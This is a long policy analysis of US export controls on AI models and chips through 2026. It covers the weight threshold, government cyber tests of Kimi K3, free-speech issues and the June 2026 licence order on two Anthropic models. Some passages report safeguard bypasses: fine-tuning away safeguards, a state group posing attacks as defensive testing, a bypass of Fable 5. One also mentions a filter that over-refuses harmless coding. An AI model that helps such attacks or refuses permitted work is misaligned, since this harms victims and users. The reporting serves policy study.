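Harithas had thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule. Instead, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation by burdening companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

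Both reasons repeat the objections to the chip limits. Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS did not specifically address the weight control. BIS did not say whether weights were safe to export or whether 10^26 was the wrong threshold, so developers could not tell whether a similar control would return. The firm also reported that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates and plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, which would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

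The announcement left the rule formally in place, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule but, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, did not indicate when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

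Because the rule was already in effect and BIS needed a new regulation to remove it, a developer that sent weights above the threshold abroad after 15 May 2025 still legally needed a licence. But nobody would have penalised it for going ahead without one while Kessler's instruction stood.

### The policy statement on AI training

The older controls on chips for China, Russia and some other countries stayed in force. On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, one of which dealt with training AI models. In this policy statement, BIS (2025) announced its view that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence end uses in Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries. It then described three situations in which the catch-all clauses of Part 744 might require a licence:

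- **Supplying the chips.** A company sends advanced chips to a cloud provider, or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
- **Changing their use.** A cloud provider that already has the chips turns them over to such training. This counts as an in-country transfer, even though nothing leaves the building.
- **Helping with the training.** A US person provides support, or performs "any contract, service, or employment", knowing that it may assist such training. This could apply to an American engineer at a foreign data centre, even if all the chips fell outside the EAR.

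In each of these situations, the controls apply only if the exporter or US person knows that the model will be used for a weapon of mass destruction, for a military-intelligence end use, or by a military-intelligence end user. Knowing that the customer is Chinese is not enough. Knowledge has its usual broad meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider buys American chips and rents them to a Chinese online shop, which trains a model to recommend products. The seller knows about the Chinese customer but has no reason to expect a weapons or intelligence use, so the policy statement does not require a licence. If the seller learns that the real customer is a Chinese signals intelligence unit, the seller needs a licence. If the provider instead signs up that unit a year after delivery, the provider itself would need one.

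Most real cases would fall in between. Morrison Foerster advised companies to treat training for a D:5 customer as a red flag, and warned that ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case. The law firm Hughes Hubbard thought the words "for or on behalf of" also covered indirect arrangements, according to *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. On that reading, a seller that had identified a Singaporean middleman would still need to ask further questions to be safe.

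BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that "could support" the forbidden uses for a D:5 party, even if the company had broken no rule. BIS would not have to prove knowledge. For a cloud provider that relies on American chips, this may be a more serious danger than a fine.

The policy statement set no minimum for training compute, so it could apply to a small missile-design model that the weight control would not have covered. But it covered only training and did not mention inference, although the BIS press release had described the guidance as a warning about "training and inference". Any restriction on a cloud provider running a finished model for a Chinese intelligence agency would have had to come from the ordinary catch-all clauses.

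### Red flags and the 10-megawatt check

A second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), added 11 red flags to BIS's existing list to help companies recognise suspicious customers. For example, a seller should be suspicious of a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or that orders a large number for delivery to a home.

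Two of the flags concern data centres. One applies when a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is buying, which suggests the chips will go elsewhere. The other applies when a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A provider with thousands of customers may find this hard to confirm, especially if some buy through subsidiaries or resellers.

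BIS separately listed seven checks that companies should make on new customers and cloud providers, especially in countries outside a group of close partners. They include examining who owns the customer and obtaining a written statement that the data centre can run the equipment. BIS also recommended site visits or independent audits. The seventh check is to find out whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. Sites at or above that size deserve extra scrutiny because they could provide a lot of computing power for training.

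The 10-megawatt figure brings back a rough measure of capability, though it is not a licensing threshold. According to Anthropic's comment, Nvidia's GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts and performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ten megawatts would power about 8,300 of these chips. If they used 40 per cent of their capacity for useful work, they would reach the old weight threshold of 10^26 operations in 139 days. Cooling and other equipment also need power, so a site of this size might take about half a year to train such a model. Many commercial sites are far larger. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to be leasing 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027.

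All this was fairly close to Glueck's January proposal because it focused on dangerous uses and large data centres, but it still gave sellers a lot of work. The older guidance had generally let them rely on a customer's word unless they noticed a red flag, but BIS now expected them to investigate every new buyer of advanced chips. The guidance documents were not regulations, but BIS could treat poor checks as an aggravating factor if it found a violation.

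In the third document, on Chinese chips, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had been made in violation of American controls, and warned that using them in any country risked breaking the EAR.

### What remained uncovered

BIS no longer enforced any listed control on model weights, but the catch-all clauses still applied to unpublished weights in the United States, as they did to any other item subject to the EAR. The Indian hospital in the earlier example could now have received its copy without a licence, and so could the Indian military laboratory, unless the developer knew of work covered by one of the weapons clauses. India is not a D:5 country, and the military-intelligence clause does not apply to it.

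The security conditions for storing weights abroad no longer applied, and in practice neither did the foreign direct product rule for weights. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a powerful model for its own use and then sold a copy to a third country, BIS had no active rule that treated the model as an American-controlled item merely because of the chips used to train it. BIS could act against misuse of the chips, but that might help little once training was over.

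The knowledge test is also a poor fit for general-purpose models. Someone buying a machine tool usually has a product in mind, but a language model's developer may not know who will use it until long after training ends. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia to train an ordinary commercial model and later give the model to an intelligence agency. Unless there were signs of this in advance, the chip seller and the cloud provider would have broken no rule. BIS's view that such training "has the potential" to help the agency is a much weaker claim than a high probability that it will.

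The guidance therefore did little about the remote access that had worried the rule's defenders. Chinese companies could keep renting advanced chips abroad for civilian work, and a dishonest customer could get the same access just by describing its work as civilian.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CNAS (2025) described it as a shift from restricting AI exports to promoting them. An executive order issued the same day gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls*, a package would include models as well as chips, software and standards. Groups of companies would propose packages for particular countries, subject to existing export controls.

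The plan called for tighter controls on rivals. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists measures to find where diversion happens, increase end-use monitoring in high-risk countries and add location verification to advanced chips. Heim had described one way to verify location, in which computers in known places send signals to the chip's server and time the replies. Signals take longer to travel further, so the delays show roughly where the server is. This could help find a smuggled chip, but it would not identify the customer using that chip over the internet.

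The White House also wanted new controls on components for chipmaking equipment, because existing controls mainly covered complete machines. It did not propose a replacement for the control on model weights.

Under the plan, the administration offered the full range of American AI products to countries that joined what it called "America's AI Alliance", PYMNTS reported in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. It also wanted a strategy to "induce" allies to adopt matching export controls, according to WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025). If they did not, the United States could extend its own controls to their products through the foreign direct product rule or impose secondary tariffs (Alvarez & Marsal, 2025).

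Anthropic had suggested something similar in April, when it proposed larger chip quotas for countries that aligned their controls with American ones. But with the quotas gone, the administration had less to offer in return, because most countries could already buy the chips without a licence. The White House showed little interest in negotiating common rules through existing international bodies, and complained that "too many" efforts by the G7, the OECD and others had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

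## How the weight threshold fares against the models of 2025 and 2026

No developer ever applied for a licence under ECCN 4E091, so nobody knows how BIS would have run the system. But two of the claims BIS made in support of it can be checked against later models. BIS said that training compute was a reasonable proxy for performance, and that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. Training compute is now a less reliable proxy. The best closed models still lead, but only by months.

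### Models above 10^26 operations

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, in February 2025, about a month after BIS issued the rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's list from about mid-2025 includes 33 models at or above 10^25. Besides Grok-3, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate above 10^26, and Epoch labels that figure (1.5 × 10^26) speculative. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026.

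Developers rarely publish these figures, so larger runs may be missing from the list. Epoch calculates compute from a model's size and data, or from the chips and time used in training, when it can find them. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal limit. The method also assumes that performance rises with compute, so its results are poor evidence that it does.

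Developers have almost certainly trained models with more compute since Grok 4. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. The largest runs of January 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, so two years of that growth would bring them to about 1.25 × 10^27. An estimate on the forum LessWrong, under *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Anthropic's Mythos at nearly the same figure, 1.3 × 10^27 operations, by assuming that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of capacity. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is roughly right, the threshold is now about a thirteenth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

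Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch projected the size of each year's largest training run and assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they had been in the past. It left out obscure models and counted all versions built on the same base model as one. On these projections, BIS would have had to raise the threshold or deal with many more developers than it had in mind. The entry contained only one automatic way to raise the threshold.

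### Whether open-weight models would have raised the threshold

BIS excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones. This exclusion would have raised the threshold only if matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations with the best published methods.

No model with published weights seems to come close to the threshold. The largest for which Epoch AI lists an estimate is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training compute. Later open-weight models used less, with Epoch's estimates for the leading ones released between May 2025 and January 2026 ranging from 4.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24.

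The open models of summer 2026 are much bigger. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and activates 95 billion of them for each token. The model card does not give the number of training tokens, but the usual formula shows how many Alibaba would have needed to reach the threshold:

**10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens**

That is about fourteen times the 12.5 trillion tokens given in *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another model from the same month. If Alibaba used 40 trillion, a generous estimate, pre-training took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning would also count, but it would have to take more than three times as many operations as pre-training for the total to exceed the threshold. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters with 104 billion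 active, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It would also need a very large amount of text, about 160 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold.

The threshold would therefore probably have stayed at 10^26. Even if xAI had published Grok-3, it would not have risen automatically, because the test depended on the most efficient published methods, not on how much compute xAI had used.

An export lawyer might have argued that BIS's remark about algorithmic improvements was an instruction to estimate how much compute today's capabilities would have required with older, less efficient algorithms, rather than a simple floor. That reading would have raised the threshold several times over. BIS never had to decide which reading was correct.

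Epoch's figures also show the effect of a rule that compares models by compute. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5, are roughly eight points apart.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Score | Licence under the January 2025 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No, below the threshold |
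| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | No, below the threshold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No, below the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No, published |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No, published |

The rule would have required a licence for Grok 4 but not for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute. Six months after Grok 4 came out, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same and was trained with roughly one eighty-sixth of the operations. BIS had written the exclusion for this situation, yet the rule would still have required a licence for Grok 4.

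The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. Still, only a very large mistake could eliminate a factor of 86. However, a single average score can hide big differences in particular skills, and these differences matter for cyberattacks.

### How capability and training compute come apart

Better algorithms explain much of the table. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 22 points higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a further improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, the company's model from a year earlier. At that rate, a result that used to take 10^26 operations takes 4 × 10^25, so the developer no longer needs a licence.

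Some of these gains come from changes to the model's architecture. In one experiment, Moonshot let each block of layers draw selectively on the output of earlier blocks, and matched a standard model's performance using 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Sparsity also helps, as in Kimi K3, which sends each token through only 16 of its 896 "experts" (small networks inside the model). *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that activating one parameter in eight is equivalent to a threefold increase in compute, and one in thirty to a sixfold increase.

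Grok 4 may be an extreme case in the other direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made. Those laboratories use a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training method before a big run. ECCN 4E091 counted the operations that trained the model itself, so it probably would not have counted the experiments.

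A developer can also gain capability through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether this lets companies with little compute keep pace, given that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Outsiders can't easily measure how much Chinese developers gain from American models, because these developers seldom disclose where their training data came from.

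Controlled experiments show more clearly what distillation can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same small model, it solved 47 per cent.

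If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, well under 1 per cent of the small model's original training compute. BIS's provision on machine-written training data applied only above 10 per cent, so it would have covered a developer that pre-trained a model on such text but not one that used this kind of distillation.

BIS also did not count the computation a model uses when it answers towards the threshold. A model uses more of it when it reasons at length before replying, or acts as an agent that tries an approach, looks at the result and tries again. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the effect of extra computation in March 2026 by having models attack a simulated company network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no change to the weights.

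Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. An export control on model weights cannot take account of this growth, which matters because the same weights are more dangerous in the hands of someone with a large data centre. A limit on chips at least affects how much the recipient can do with the weights.

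Among models that one developer trains with the same methods at about the same time, the one trained with more compute will usually be better. Compute is a much worse guide when comparing models from different companies and years, and an export threshold has to cover models from all of them.

### What the British and American governments found in Kimi K3

Testing what a model can do is a more direct approach. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published early results on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

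*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reproducing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

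For the second test, the institutes gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. For comparison, the table includes GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most cyber-capable closed US models |
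|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Vulnerabilities exploited up to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of its attempts. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

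These results should be treated with caution. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate of anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

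The institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the comparison therefore does not cover those models as their developers serve them. This matters a lot for judging hosted access, but the comparison is the right one for judging theft, since anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards too.

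### Is it still worth guarding closed weights?

The assessment supports guarding the weights of closed models, because a thief would gain capabilities that the open models tested don't have. Someone who stole the weights of a leading American model in July 2026 could have used it to fully exploit about half of a set of real browser vulnerabilities. Neither of the two open models tested could fully exploit any of them.

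But this advantage does not last long. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, down from an earlier six to ten. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Across all subjects, Epoch found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski call the cyber gap "real but narrowing". That seems fair, but the estimates use different tests, and Epoch's October figure is no smaller than UK AISI's July one.

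Protecting a closed model's weights therefore keeps its abilities out of general circulation for perhaps half a year. That delay can be valuable. Software companies can use it to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers have equally good tools, and the staged release that BIS had hoped for in 2025 works on the same principle. But such a short delay is a weak reason to require a licence for the same model for years, as the fixed threshold would have done.

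The results also make compute harder to defend as the trigger. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, but the model is far behind the best closed models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from a test of exploits than from an operation count or a general benchmark score.

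### Controlling weights after publication

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under its own custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The January 2025 rule would not have restricted the release, because it did not cover published weights.

Few people think a government can recall a published model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. Many signatories also sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models.

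Open models have been used defensively in at least one real case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls the defensive argument overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

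Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions would push users towards smuggled chips, unmonitored services and suppliers in other countries, leaving governments less able to see what those users do. This is plausible for people who already want to avoid oversight, but less so for an ordinary business that could pay for a hosted model.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is hardware, since Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems of 64 or more AI chips, and most people who download the weights cannot use them well on their own. Governments can regulate the sale of those chips, and the cloud companies that rent them out can ask who is using them. The controls on US persons still cover engineers who adapt published models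 for foreign weapons programmes.

Hardware is a much weaker chokepoint for small models. Gomes notes that people now run compressed models on consumer computers. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on that scale would fall below any compute threshold. A government that wanted to keep such a model from spreading would have to act before anyone published it, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States.

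### Free speech and the encryption cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak. Two disputes about encryption in the 1990s raised the question of whether requiring a licence to publish software is a prior restraint.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend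 a refusal promptly in court. But they stressed that their ruling did not treat all software as speech.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a new appeals ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore well known as an argument but is not binding precedent.

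Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the same kind of code in electronic form. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that ruling still stands. The court added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and can show that the harm is real. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

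Weights are a harder case than source code because a programmer can learn how a method works by reading its code, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. People mostly download weights to run the model, which makes them seem closer to a machine than to a text. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and they need them to check each other's results. A court might also notice that the government has long treated publication as a reason not to control technology and software.

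*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible advice for a legislator, because a court could otherwise strike the system down after developers and officials have spent years building around it. The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that the protections would have to include clear written criteria, a short deadline for the licensing decision and prompt judicial review.

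Ordinary export licensing provides little of this. Officials can refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of their decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. ECCN 4E091 largely avoided the issue by controlling only private transfers, which look more like ordinary trade than publication does. A licence to publish would need its own procedure. Even if it were lawful, it would bind American developers, while Moonshot and Alibaba, which published the strongest open models of summer 2026, could continue publishing from China.

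## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

BIS never enforced its control on model weights. The United States first used export law against particular AI models in June 2026, when it restricted access to two closed models that customers used over the internet. It relied partly on a catch-all clause about foreign military intelligence, but applied the restriction to every foreign person.

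### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before releasing it. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests to decide which models the system would cover. The President explicitly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

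A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

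At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, the company would need an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted this passage in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

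Under the EAR, a foreign person is any organisation incorporated outside the United States or, with a few exceptions, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The order therefore applied to both a Canadian engineer in San Francisco and a bank in Singapore. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, although the January 2025 rule had exempted permanent staff.

Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

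Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult even with more time. Many businesses build a hosted model into their own products, so the developer may see a request from a company's software without knowing who typed it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

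### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

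The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, probably because officials could approve its short list of users by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

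Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also refused harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give government testers computing power and earlier access to important new models. It said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones. Officials therefore seem to have kept an informal say over who could use Mythos 5 even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

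Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### How a clause about military intelligence came to cover everyone

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, a type of notice BIS had often used for chips. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

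The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This power applies to the technology itself, so it could support a restriction on all foreign recipients. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

The Act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic Members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as required, and if not, what authority it had to skip those steps.

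The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the rule on military-intelligence end uses and end users. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when the agency sees an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for military intelligence in a listed country or divert it to that use.

The possibility of diversion probably explains how Commerce got from a short list of countries to the whole world. It has not published its reasoning, but the argument would have to run roughly like this:

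1. The models could help a Chinese or Russian military-intelligence service carry out cyberattacks.
2. Such a service would not open an account in its own name. It could use a front company in any country, or a foreign national living in the United States.
3. Anthropic could not reliably tell these accounts from ordinary ones.
4. Every foreign account therefore carried a risk of diversion and needed a licence.

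The second step is realistic, because in September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group used ordinary commercial accounts and got the agent to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* links the June order to a concern that a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic does not mention this concern in its own account.

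The fourth step is much weaker. Nationality is a poor guide to diversion, since an American citizen can also open an account for a foreign intelligence service, and a front company can incorporate in Delaware. The argument would also apply to almost any product a spy might want to buy. If BIS can require a licence for every foreign buyer because one of them might be a front, the list of countries in section 744.22 hardly limits anything.

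Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models would serve. The omission matters because the EAR define "military-intelligence end use" narrowly.

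Commerce may have meant to rely on section 4817 for the worldwide reach and on section 744.22(b) for the quick procedure. Each section would then cover the other's gaps, but the House members' question about skipped steps would matter more.

### Is hosted access an export?

Both grounds allow Commerce to control exports, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on its server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

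- **The weights.** These fit the regulations best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the files, and Anthropic might need some of those employees to fix the safeguards.
- **The outputs.** The EAR define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps somebody build controlled hacking software might qualify, and the user does receive the answer.
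- **Access to the running model.** This is the broadest possibility and the closest to what Commerce ordered.

The argument about outputs could justify restricting some answers, but it is hard to see how it could justify restricting all of them. A translated menu, for example, is not technology for developing anything. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that Commerce named the two models as the controlled items. Commerce did not mention particular outputs or say which controlled products they would help to develop.

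The argument about access contradicts what BIS had told companies for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its interpretation of the law, but BIS gave companies no public warning before doing so.

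To restrict foreign users inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user types a prompt and reads a reply without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay concludes that if this is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals in the United States.

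The government could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this with Claude.

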